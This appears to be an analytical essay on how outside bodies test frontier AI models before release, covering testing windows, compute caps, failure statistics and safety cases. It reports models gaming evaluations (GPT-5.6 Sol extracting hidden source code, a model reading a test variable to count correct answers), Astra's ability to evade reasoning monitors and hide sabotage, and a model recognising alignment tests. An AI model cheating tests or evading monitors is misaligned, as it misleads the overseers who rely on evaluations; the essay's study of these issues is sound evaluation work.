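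In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR made its reliance on the developer's answers easier to see by listing its key assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's assertions. One assumption was that training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead the evaluation. OpenAI asserted, among other things, that the model's relevant abilities were not artificially suppressed. Testers could look for a suppressed ability by fine-tuning the model, but they would need training records to check what the training had rewarded.

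METR leaned on OpenAI in a different way in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

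| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's support for OpenAI's below-threshold determination thus rested partly on figures from OpenAI.

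Such figures can be wrong without any bad faith. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that several scores had changed within hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it was looking into changing it back. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. It also retired a protein test after noticing that some interim versions of a model had used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. Testers who used OpenAI's version of that test would have had the same problem.

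A developer might instead offer a general assurance that its internal results don't contradict the testers' findings. This is less useful than the results themselves, because the developer decides what counts as a contradiction. It might see no conflict between scores of 5.5% and 11.5% because both are low, while a tester tracking the pace of progress would see that one is more than double the other. Testers can make that judgement themselves if they have the scores and the settings used to produce them.

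METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR understood that these teams were checking for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

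### What the EU Code and AEF-1 require

According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give evaluators "appropriate" information and time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues also describe AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025. Its "minimum operating conditions" include "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

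AEF-1 sensibly ties access to the question under test. Testers who want to know whether an agent suspects a test could argue that they need its complete reasoning, and that runs with most of the summaries missing are not enough, but testers giving the same model a multiple-choice exam could not. Charnock and colleagues point out, however, that neither document specifies when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and a tester could both cite the standard and still disagree over whether the developer must provide a list of scores or only a general assurance.

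Charnock and colleagues also observe that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive. Requiring developers to provide information does not solve this unless evaluators can check it, for example by rerunning a sample of the developers' tests.

### Recording where each input came from

Testers can protect their independence by using their own tasks and at least one scaffold of their own, so that the central result does not depend on the developer being right. They can also tell readers what they still needed from the developer. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions and lists material that Anthropic supplied, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

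OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The list has no entry for who supplied each input, which would be cheap to add. For three of the tests discussed above, a short version might look like this:

| Test | Made by the testers | Supplied by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5's safeguards | The attack and its scaffold | The malicious queries |
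| UK AISI on Astra's cyber runs | The simulated tasks | Reasoning summaries, many of them missing |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The tasks and the scaffold | Raw reasoning, other benchmark scores and answers to a questionnaire |

A record like this is most useful if it also explains how the conclusion would change if a supplied input were wrong. UK AISI's finding on GPT-5.5 would hold even if OpenAI had chosen the queries poorly, because an attack that defeats the safeguards on OpenAI's own list shows a failure whatever the list leaves out. METR's finding on Sol depends more on what OpenAI supplied. Without OpenAI's scores, METR would have had only the long-term trend to compare with estimates that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

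## Using a short testing window

Outside testers have usually had little time to check a developer's figures, try a second scaffold or rerun a suspicious result. Governments and developers rarely publish the length of a testing window, so the record is incomplete.

### How long testers have had

| Tester and model | Year | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | One week |
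| UK AISI and Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Less than a week |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 2 to 9 April, at most six working days |
| UK AISI and CAISI, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | OpenAI gives no dates |
| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | "Limited", with no length given |

The 2025 figures come from Charnock and colleagues, who in January 2026 could find no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days to test a model. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That gap doesn't show when the institute started testing.

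Sometimes testers get no window at all. In late September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order letting developers of the most capable models volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days, but Trump put off signing it because he worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over their competitors, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

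Accounts of the order differ on which release ends the 30 days. *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes access before a model goes to "other trusted partners", while the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes access before a broader release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which went to selected companies and not to the public. If only a broader release counts, partners could use a model for weeks before the government finished testing it.

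The framework that puts the order into practice was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If the British institute has to wait for American agencies to finish, as it did for 17 days in September, it can test only in the time left before the release.

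### The EU's 20 business days

The usual standard for a testing window comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Developers who sign this voluntary code agree to give evaluators enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues write that the Code "requires" 20 days for most evaluations, which slightly overstates its wording. A tester with a very new method could argue for more time, and a developer could argue for less if the tester is repeating a familiar test.

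The American limit of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it is nearly the same length as the European period, but it is a maximum, while the European period is a minimum.

The Code expects independent outside evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks it has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different way of causing harm, and it must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra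 uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A tight launch schedule does not qualify as an exception. The exception for similar models will probably matter most in practice, because developers now update their models so often. Its weakness is that it relies on lightweight benchmarks, which can miss an improvement that shows up only when a model works for a long time.

The Code covers its signatories' obligations to evaluators, but it does not entitle UK AISI or CAISI to 20 days for their own testing. Its 20-day period is still a reasonable standard for judging how much time they get.

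### What fits in 5 days and in 20

The table below shows how a team might divide up each window, using assumed numbers of days. The team is testing for one dangerous ability, such as hacking, and already has its test tasks. Its members work on weekdays, while the model can run overnight.

| Step | What the testers do | 5-day window | 20-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Connect to the model, record its version and settings, check which safeguards are off | 1 | 2 |
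| First runs | Try every task once or twice | 1 | 2 |
| Debugging | Find failures that come from tools, time limits or refusals | 1 | 3 |
| Better elicitation | Improve the prompts and scaffold on practice tasks | 0 | 6 |
| Repeats | Run the final set-up many times | 1 | 3 |
| Expert review | Probe the model by hand and read its transcripts | 0 | 2 |
| Write-up | Report the result and its limits | 1 | 2 |

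Set-up problems can prevent even a developer working on its own systems from running every test. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on only 34 of the 40 exercises in CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, because of infrastructure problems, according to the model's system card.

Some failures in first runs are real and others come from broken tests, so testers have to debug to tell them apart. For McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers had to rerun every attempt in which a single call to the model had hit a 90-minute time limit. Some errors take far longer to find, and a five-day test would probably miss them. In July, OpenAI used the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, to score GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had found that the grader could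 not reliably trace a flaw to its cause, which limited how accurate the scores could be.

When the testing window is short, evaluators cut elicitation first. Suppose each round takes two working days, with a long run overnight and then time to read the transcripts and change the scaffold. The 20-day plan has room for three rounds and the 5-day plan for none. This is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' view that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests, which suggests that even 20 days is not generous.

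Expert review can overlap with the other steps if a testing body has enough people. UK AISI has about 100 staff, and its specialists needed six hours to develop the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Testers can also save time by giving the developer a short summary before release and publishing the full report later.

A short window leaves little room for mistakes. If the team loses two days to a wrong setting, it loses 40% of a 5-day window but only 10% of a 20-day one. Charnock and colleagues note that developers cannot make up for a short window just by handing over more documents, since hurried testers will not have time to read them.

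Five days of testing can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger in that time is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the testers will have skipped most of the work that might have revealed one.

### What UK AISI left unfinished on Astra

The best-documented case of unfinished work is UK AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what the model is doing and why. OpenAI's misalignment monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, so they would be less effective if the model could hide its intentions.

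The institute ran four tests, none of which had the model carry out a long task with tools. One measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning, since a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes. Astra could solve problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take them under 4 minutes. Another test measured whether a model could control how its reasoning looked when instructed to, which Astra did in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. The other two tests examined how readable Astra's reasoning was and how often summaries of it were missing.

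UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not complete its agentic tests, in which a model works through a task step by step, so it did not establish whether Astra could get past a monitor in practice. It also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In its account, OpenAI does not explicitly say that the agentic tests were left incomplete for lack of time. Other problems, such as the missing reasoning summaries, may have contributed.

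The institute also left smaller questions open. It thought the maths result might be too high because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data. It could have checked this with new problems. It had tested how readable the model's reasoning was only in single exchanges, and had early evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in a long task.

The missing tests matter because OpenAI's own agentic tests gave mixed results. OpenAI secretly instructed Astra to sabotage simulated company systems while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. A monitor designed for the test, which could also see the model's actions, caught nearly all the sabotage. But OpenAI's production system sometimes didn't give the sabotage top priority, the level that alerts its security team. An outside team could have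 checked whether monitors that see actions are as reliable as OpenAI found, though UK AISI had not done so when the model came out.

UK AISI rightly made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Readers who saw only the four results might still overestimate or underestimate it. The results show that Astra is better equipped to evade monitors than earlier models were, but not how often it would succeed.

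Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. It found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts from the developer could help settle such doubts, but evaluators would need time to study them.

### Compute as a second clock

A test can also end too early because the model uses up its token budget. GPT-5.5 was still improving when it reached UK AISI's caps of 50 million tokens for a narrow cyber task and 100 million for a cyber range. Its published scores would therefore likely have been higher with a larger budget.

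In July 2026, UK AISI warned that this was a general problem. Its *More compute, more capability* compared how models did with small and large token budgets. For about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks, models succeeded only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token cap also greatly affected time horizons, which UK AISI measures at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger cap. A government that relied on tests with the smaller cap would have underestimated both what the models could do and how quickly they were improving.

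Low caps do the most damage on long tasks. The institute found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

Doubling the budget lets a model complete tasks about 2 to 2.7 times as long, provided it is otherwise able to do them. A cap on the budget rules out the longest tasks first, and these are the most relevant to a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level.

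McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large compute budgets than older ones. Testing both under the same cap can therefore hide more of the new model's ability and understate its improvement over its predecessor. On a test of medical answers, however, every model stopped improving within the budget that evaluators normally use. UK AISI thinks larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

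Running the tests also takes calendar time. The narrow cyber suite in McFadyen and colleagues' study has 71 tasks with five attempts at each, so at 50 million tokens per attempt it could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. Ten attempts at each of two ranges, at 100 million tokens per attempt, could use another 2 billion. Finishing in three days of continuous running would take about 4.6 million tokens a minute. The real total would be lower because successful attempts end early, but a bug that forced a complete rerun could double it. The developer limits how fast testers can use the model, so it also controls how quickly they can finish. The EU Code accordingly calls for enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns.

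Money is less likely to be the main constraint for a suite of this size. UK AISI reported in March 2026 that average costs on another set of cyber tests ranged from under $1 to nearly $100 a run. Even at $100 a run, the narrow suite's 355 attempts would cost $35,500. CAISI, which has much less funding than its British counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times.

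Running many attempts at once does not make up for a short testing window. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where an agent keeps working in the same environment, as it does when it hacks into a network. An agent has to take the steps of a long attack in order. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in hardened software, the model's campaigns lasted several days. A tester with a five-day window might have time for one such campaign, but not to learn from it and try again.

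Since computing tends to get cheaper, a result can also become less reassuring over time even if the model doesn't change. An attack that needs a billion tokens may be too expensive for most criminals this year and affordable later. Testers can allow for this by publishing how the score changes with the compute budget. If the score levelled off well before the cap, more compute would probably not have changed the result. If it was still rising at the cap, the score is best read as a minimum.

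### Longer windows mean older checkpoints

Lengthening a short testing window can mean testing an older version of the model, because the developer is still improving it during the tests. If training continues until release, testers who start 20 business days before launch are working on a version that is four weeks old by then. Charnock and colleagues warn that the tested version may be too different from the one the company releases. The developer can avoid this by stopping training when the tests start, but then it has to delay the release or give up four weeks of improvement.

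A rough comparison suggests that a thorough test of an older checkpoint is usually more informative than a hurried test of the final one. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow by about 15% in four weeks. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied the measured length by seven. A hurried test with a low token cap can therefore miss far more capability than four weeks of progress would add.

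That comparison uses an average trend across many models, but a single model can improve much faster during its final training, as the two Mythos Preview checkpoints suggest. So testers who work on an early version still need some time with the launch checkpoint.

Staged access would provide both. Testers would use an early checkpoint to set up, debug and improve their scaffold, then switch to the launch checkpoint for the final runs. Under the 20-day plan's assumptions, the first four steps take 13 days and the last three take 7. With another day to connect to the new version, the developer would have to keep the launch checkpoint unchanged for 8 working days instead of 20. Apollo did something similar with GPT-5.5, comparing a representative checkpoint of the final model with an earlier one.

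The EU Code fits this approach fairly well. It calls for developers to run lighter tests at chosen points during a model's development, and it lets them reuse earlier parts of a risk assessment that are still appropriate. The burden falls mostly on the developer, which must support testers while training the model and show outsiders an unfinished product for longer. A scaffold tuned on the early checkpoint may also suit the final one less well, so testers should leave time for at least one round of adjustment.

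Testers can shorten the early steps by preparing tests in advance and trying them on models that are already public. When a new model arrives, they will have fixed most of the suite's bugs and will have earlier scores for comparison. But tests go out of date quickly. Between GPT-5.5 in April and Astra in September, OpenAI retired two sets of cyber exercises because its models had become too good at them. A testing body that spends months perfecting a suite may find that the next model solves all of it.

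UK AISI is also developing ways to use runs with small compute budgets to predict how a model would do with a large one, and to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Both could save days of running time. For now, testers can run a few of the hardest tasks with a much larger budget to see whether the scores on the rest are likely to be too low.

Testing after release removes the deadline, and testers can use the exact version that customers have. UK AISI could finish its agentic tests of Astra this way. But by then the developer has already decided to release the model. If later tests show that the model had crossed a threshold, the company will have released it without the safeguards that its framework required. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back.

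Public access also gives testers less than they have before launch. The public model has its safeguards on, and Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits may prevent testers from collecting enough data. Testing after release therefore works best if the developer agrees beforehand to keep the testers' special access open, including access to any helpful-only model, until they have finished.

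## Judging whether a short test can confirm that a model is below a threshold

When a model fails a government test, its developer may use the failure to support a determination that the model is below the threshold. This assumes that a model that failed every attempt has almost no chance of succeeding under the same conditions, that it would also fail with better prompts or a better scaffold, and that a model that cannot do the test tasks cannot do what the threshold describes.

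Failing a short test may not show that a model is below a threshold, for three reasons. The testers may have run too few trials to tell a model that never succeeds from one that occasionally does. They may have done too little elicitation to bring out what the model can do. The test tasks may also differ from the threshold's wording, so a model could fail them all and still meet the definition. A short testing window makes all three problems worse, but statistics can measure only the uncertainty from having too few trials.

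### How much a run of failures rules out

To find the highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with *n* failures in a row, testers set the chance of such a run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the exact version of the 3/*n* rule of thumb, which is a little too high when *n* is small.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
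|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

UK AISI makes ten attempts per model on its cyber ranges, so a model that succeeds one time in four could still fail all ten. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each scenario on its own ranges. GPT-5.5 failed all 16 at a scenario that required forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic, but its success rate could still be as high as 17%. GPT-5.4 failed all 16 attempts to get past a firewall in a different scenario, which the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 was worse at the task or could do it occasionally and was unlucky.

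An attacker may also make more attempts than the testers did. To be 95% confident that an attacker who makes *A* attempts has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, testers need about 4.3 × *A* straight failures, where 4.3 is ln 20 divided by ln 2. If a criminal group could make 60 attempts, the testers would need about 260 straight failures.

The number of different targets also matters, because OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to "many" hardened systems. If testers pick five such systems at random and the model breaks into none of them, it could still be able to break into up to 45% of all such systems. Making a thousand attempts at each of the five would not lower that figure.

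### Why more trials do not close the other gaps

The bound describes one model working with one scaffold, one budget and one set of tasks, and a simple calculation shows how little extra trials can help. Suppose a model really is above the threshold. A test will reveal this only if the elicitation is good enough (probability *e*), the tasks are ones that such a model can do (probability *t*), and at least one attempt succeeds. If these are independent, the probability β that the test misses the ability is

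β = 1 − *e* × *t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With invented but plausible values of 0.7 for *e* and *t* and 0.3 for *p*, β is 52% with ten trials and 51% with 60. Raising *e* to 0.9 lowers β to 39% with ten trials. A tester who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was above the threshold would lower that estimate to about 12% after ten failures, 11% after 60, or 9% after ten failures with the better elicitation.

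UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. It should help testers use a short window well, but it does not help with *e* or *t*.

Mismatched tasks have been a known problem for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved from capture-the-flag exercises to custom ranges because the exercises were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. In July 2026 UK AISI wrote that the ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

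Failing a test that is easier than the threshold is good evidence that a model is below it. For example, a model that repeatedly fails to break into a weakly defended network is very unlikely to be able to break into a hardened one. If the test is harder than the threshold, failure is poor evidence, because the model might still meet the threshold.

### OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 was not Critical

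In April 2026, OpenAI had to rule out both zero-day exploits and new start-to-finish attacks on hardened targets before it could place GPT-5.5 below its Critical threshold.

For zero-day exploits, the main evidence was VulnLMP, OpenAI's internal test on real, widely used software, including browsers. The model had access to source code and a research scaffold that could pursue many lines of investigation at once. OpenAI treated a crash in the target program only as a lead, and wanted reproducible results and proof that the flaw mattered for security.

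GPT-5.5 found credible memory errors in hardened programs. In some cases it gained partial control, meaning it could read or alter memory it should not see, or change what the program did next. It did not turn any of these errors into a complete working exploit. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was bad at choosing which leads to pursue further and at turning crashes into something it could control.

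This is better evidence than a count of failures because it shows how far the model got and why it stopped. It is also less reassuring than "no working exploit" sounds, since GPT-5.5 had already done a good part of the work. Outsiders could not check any of this. OpenAI did not name the projects or say how many projects and attempts there were, so outsiders cannot calculate a bound or judge whether the sample was large enough to support any claim about "many" systems.

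The evidence on start-to-finish attacks was thinner. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's cyber ranges, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI built the scenarios around weaknesses that are common in real networks, so passing them did not prove that the model could attack hardened targets. OpenAI ruled out this ability mainly because the model had done poorly, in other tests, at finding and exploiting new flaws. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because an attacker can combine known weaknesses in a new way without finding a new flaw, and a model might too.

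UK AISI's tests could not rule out that GPT-5.5 was Critical. Its ranges at the time relied on unpatched software, misconfigured systems and reused passwords. Dozens of failures on The Last Ones would have been good evidence that the model could not attack anything harder. But it completed the range at least once, so that range could no longer help rule out Critical. A success on a weakly defended network also could not show that the model was Critical. The model failed Cooling Tower, but ten failures there would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and the range simulates an industrial control system, which is only one kind of target.

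CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag exercises and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. But when its specialists probed the model by hand, they saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so this suggests that GPT-5.5 had not made a sudden leap. Because this conclusion depends on a comparison, it can be no more reliable than the earlier model's rating.

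OpenAI also reported results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models' hacking skills. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and had an average success rate of 26%, up from GPT-5.4's 9%. Irregular thought GPT-5.5 could significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers but was weak in operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

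In OpenAI's account, neither government body judged whether the model reached the Critical threshold. Their results were consistent with a High rating, but would also have been consistent with a somewhat stronger model. OpenAI based its determination mostly on VulnLMP. A short outside test could have overturned that determination by producing a working exploit, but could not have confirmed it.

### The December 2026 result

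UK AISI needed only a short testing window to produce evidence that models were above a threshold. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had completed the institute's hardest cyber range in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor.

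Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's cyber and autonomous systems team, it was built to test whether a model could find a way in that nobody had planted.

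*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The company's systems were split into three separately managed parts: corporate, management and research. Protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that guards individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login credentials. It was told to obtain the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part, and received no further guidance.

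| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The earlier formula, reversed, gives a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence for 12 successes out of 12. One success would have shown that the model could do the task, and the repeats show that it can do so reliably and cheaply.

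The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- UK AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines had only the security patches available before September 2026.
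- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. UK AISI says the models in effect started from assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test the two starting points, outside and inside the network, separately.

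The result still supports a Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that UK AISI linked it to OpenAI's condition on new, start-to-finish attacks. The models had only a high-level goal and no planted route. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The result fits two terms in the condition least well: "end-to-end", because of the router error, and "hardened targets", because Zero Energy is a single network with some protections turned off.

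The Critical rating would stand even if the router error had spoiled the whole Zero Energy test, because either condition is enough for that rating and OpenAI already had evidence on zero-day exploits. Besides the browser attack it reported in September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. During another test, the model discovered and used two zero-day flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

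The institute also had enough time. It tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Four days were enough because the institute had already spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and because it could run attempts in parallel. If it had run them one after another, it could have completed about six at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed and only two at GPT-6 Astra's.

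Another outside tester's report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Irregular may have set a higher bar for "fully hardened" than UK AISI or OpenAI did. Even so, its result has the usual weakness of negative findings, because someone who had read only that might have concluded that the model was below Critical, though OpenAI had a working browser exploit.

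Zero Energy also provides evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, as OpenAI had decided when it released the model in July. The absence of defenders and the accidental head start make the Astra models' successes less impressive but Sol's failures more convincing, because Sol failed even with those advantages. The three gaps remain. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its success rate could still be as high as 22%. UK AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the outcome. The result also covers only one network. It is still probably the best outside evidence for Sol's rating on start-to-finish attacks, but it came nearly five months after the release.

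### Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a later version of the model behind most of the July incident, was below the higher of the company's two biology thresholds. The higher one covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and the lower one covers help with existing ones.

The gap between test tasks and threshold is widest for biological weapons. In cybersecurity, testers can check whether a model can break into a simulated network. But nobody can responsibly have a model design a new pathogen and then make the pathogen to see whether it works. Every experiment must use a substitute, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, predicting how a harmless protein behaves or advising experts in an invented scenario. If the model does badly on the substitutes, testers still have to argue that a model able to help with a novel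 weapon would have done well on them.

Government bodies could help with that argument, because they know things about weapons and attackers that companies don't. For example, CAISI worked with other US agencies to test whether GPT-5.5 could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security.

UK AISI had access to a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but the finding it reported in December concerned alignment. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is not direct evidence about biology, but it suggests readers should be cautious about any test in which the model might have had a reason to hold back. Unless a government body says which biology tests it ran on Mythos 5.2 and what it found, the determination is best read as Anthropic's alone.

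### Writing the argument down

In November 2024, UK AISI published a template intended to make such reasoning easier to check. It covers the part of a safety case that deals with offensive cyber ability. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and an inability safety case argues that the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

The value of a safety case comes from breaking a broad claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each. A rough case for OpenAI's determination on GPT-5.5 might look like this:

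| What the argument needs | Evidence available in April 2026 | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot write zero-day exploits for many hardened systems | VulnLMP produced no complete exploit | OpenAI |
| It cannot carry out a new start-to-finish attack on a hardened target | Weak results at finding and exploiting new flaws | OpenAI in part; outside testers had only easier ranges |
| The testers made enough attempts | Long campaigns, but no published count | OpenAI |
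| They brought out the model's full ability | Large amounts of compute and many parallel lines of research | OpenAI; UK AISI saw scores still rising at its own token caps |
| The tested version matches the released one | A "representative" checkpoint for outside testers | OpenAI |

The table shows that the claim about start-to-finish attacks is the weakest, since neither OpenAI nor the government bodies had tested it directly. A reader of the system card could easily miss this, because the evidence is spread over several sections and the conclusion is a single sentence. A government tester's few days would have been most useful for testing that claim on a range like Zero Energy, but UK AISI did not have one yet.

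An inability case organises existing evidence without adding to it. A company can fill in every row and still be wrong, and a tidy structure may give weak evidence more authority than it deserves. The hardest judgement is whether the list of routes to harm is complete, which experiments on the listed routes cannot settle. But when a case turns out to be wrong, readers can see which row failed. The structure also helps with a short test, because the developer and the testers can agree on the rows before the testing window opens, leaving the testers to spend their time on the least certain ones.

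### Leaving a margin

A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level at which it thinks the danger begins. If the developer treats a model as dangerous once it can do tasks somewhat easier than those in the threshold, a modest test error will not lead it to release a dangerous model without the required safeguards.

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 show one way to choose such a level. In the test of whether a model can pick out proteins that bind to a target, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50%. It reasoned that biological experiments are slow and costly, and that errors compound across steps. A ten-step project succeeds about once in a thousand tries if each step works half the time, and about one time in three if each step works 90% of the time. A model that scores well below 50% is therefore far from useful on this measure, and testers do not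 need hundreds of trials to establish this.

A margin can make up for too few trials quite easily, but making up for poor elicitation is harder. UK AISI's larger token cap made the measured task length about seven times longer, so a tester limited to the smaller cap would need at least a sevenfold margin to make up for the cap alone. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, that is about 13 months of progress. The tester would need an even larger margin to allow for weak prompts, a poor scaffold or sandbagging.

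Few frontier models are now that far below the threshold in cybersecurity. Fifteen weeks after publishing its determination on GPT-5.5, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Astra is a different model, so the April finding on GPT-5.5 was not necessarily wrong, but a comfortable margin can disappear within months from one model to the next.

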